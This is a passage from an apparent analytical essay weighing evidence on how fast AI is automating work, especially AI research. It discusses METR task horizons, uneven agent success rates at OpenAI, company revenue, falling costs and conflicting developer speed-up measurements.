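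Naam's comparison is a convincing reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of unsupervised work, but it is weaker evidence that real work is not following the trend. The 2.2 hours at OpenAI in October 2026 is about what METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. A forecaster could start by assuming that unassisted work trails METR's tests by a little over a year, then check whether the delay grows.

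An average horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such uneven abilities "jagged" and proposes publishing a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have completed some of the remaining tasks after a researcher stepped in.

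Another possible objection is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Naam's comparison can't rule this out because it uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that AI has automated some components of AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the whole process. METR, by contrast, found that Anthropic's models are accelerating AI progress, so there may be a real difference between the companies.

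### What revenue adds

Revenue is separate from the tests, so AI companies can't raise it by training on leaked questions. The revenue result also counts against the view, common among people who expect slow change, that AI is becoming impressive much faster than it is becoming useful. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected unusually fast AI progress, yet the three companies' revenue was almost twice the respondents' median forecast. Epoch AI thinks the rest of the survey largely fits the view, however.

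People can pay for an AI tool without handing it a whole job. In Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Revenue can grow several-fold this way, as more people use AI for more parts of their work. Workers receive about half of world output, or roughly $60 trillion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $131 billion is about 0.2% of that. Revenue of this size is consistent with AI helping a great deal with tasks, but doesn't suggest that it has replaced workers on a large scale.

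Revenue can be small even if AI does a lot of work, because prices are falling. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. A customer who needed only last year's performance could get the same amount of work for about 8% of the price, so revenue from that customer would fall by about 92%.

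Revenue can also rise even if models don't become more useful. A good sales team can persuade companies to pay for trials that don't lead to lasting use, and a developer that was short of computing power can sell more of the same model once new data centres open. Renewals are better evidence of usefulness than first purchases, because a customer who renews after a year has had time to compare what the model costs with the work it does, while a new customer is relying partly on what they expect it to do.

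### How much faster do people work?

Measures of developer speed-up address the question more directly because they compare people's output with and without AI, but their results conflict. In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Later speed-up factors are higher but differ widely, at 1.04 to 1.2 in METR's second study and 4 among Anthropic's staff.

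Better models explain some of the difference between the first trial and the later figures, but the way people measure speed-up matters too. In the first trial, the developers' estimates implied a speed-up factor of 1.25, but timing their work gave 0.84, so they overestimated by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, their factor of 4 would be about 2.7, still far above METR's range. METR's range is probably too low, because many developers won't work without AI. METR has also tried estimating time savings from transcripts of coding agents, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

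OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and researchers might overestimate a tool they enjoy, but 1.7 falls between METR's range and the Anthropic estimate.

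Records of activity are easier to collect but harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers are each writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company notes that its computing power has also grown. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, 62% more than in September. That figure is based on the list price a customer would pay, not on what the agents produced. A decline in requests for human help may be more informative. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

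Some of the estimates may also conflict because they cover different amounts of a person's work. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times faster. The overall speed-up is only 1.8, and even instant coding would raise it only to 2. A researcher thinking only of coding could sincerely report a factor of 10, although the speed-up measured over the whole week would be less than 2. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time as agents take over the rest. Its agents still do very little high-level planning, so for now deciding what to work on is among the tasks that limit the overall speed-up.
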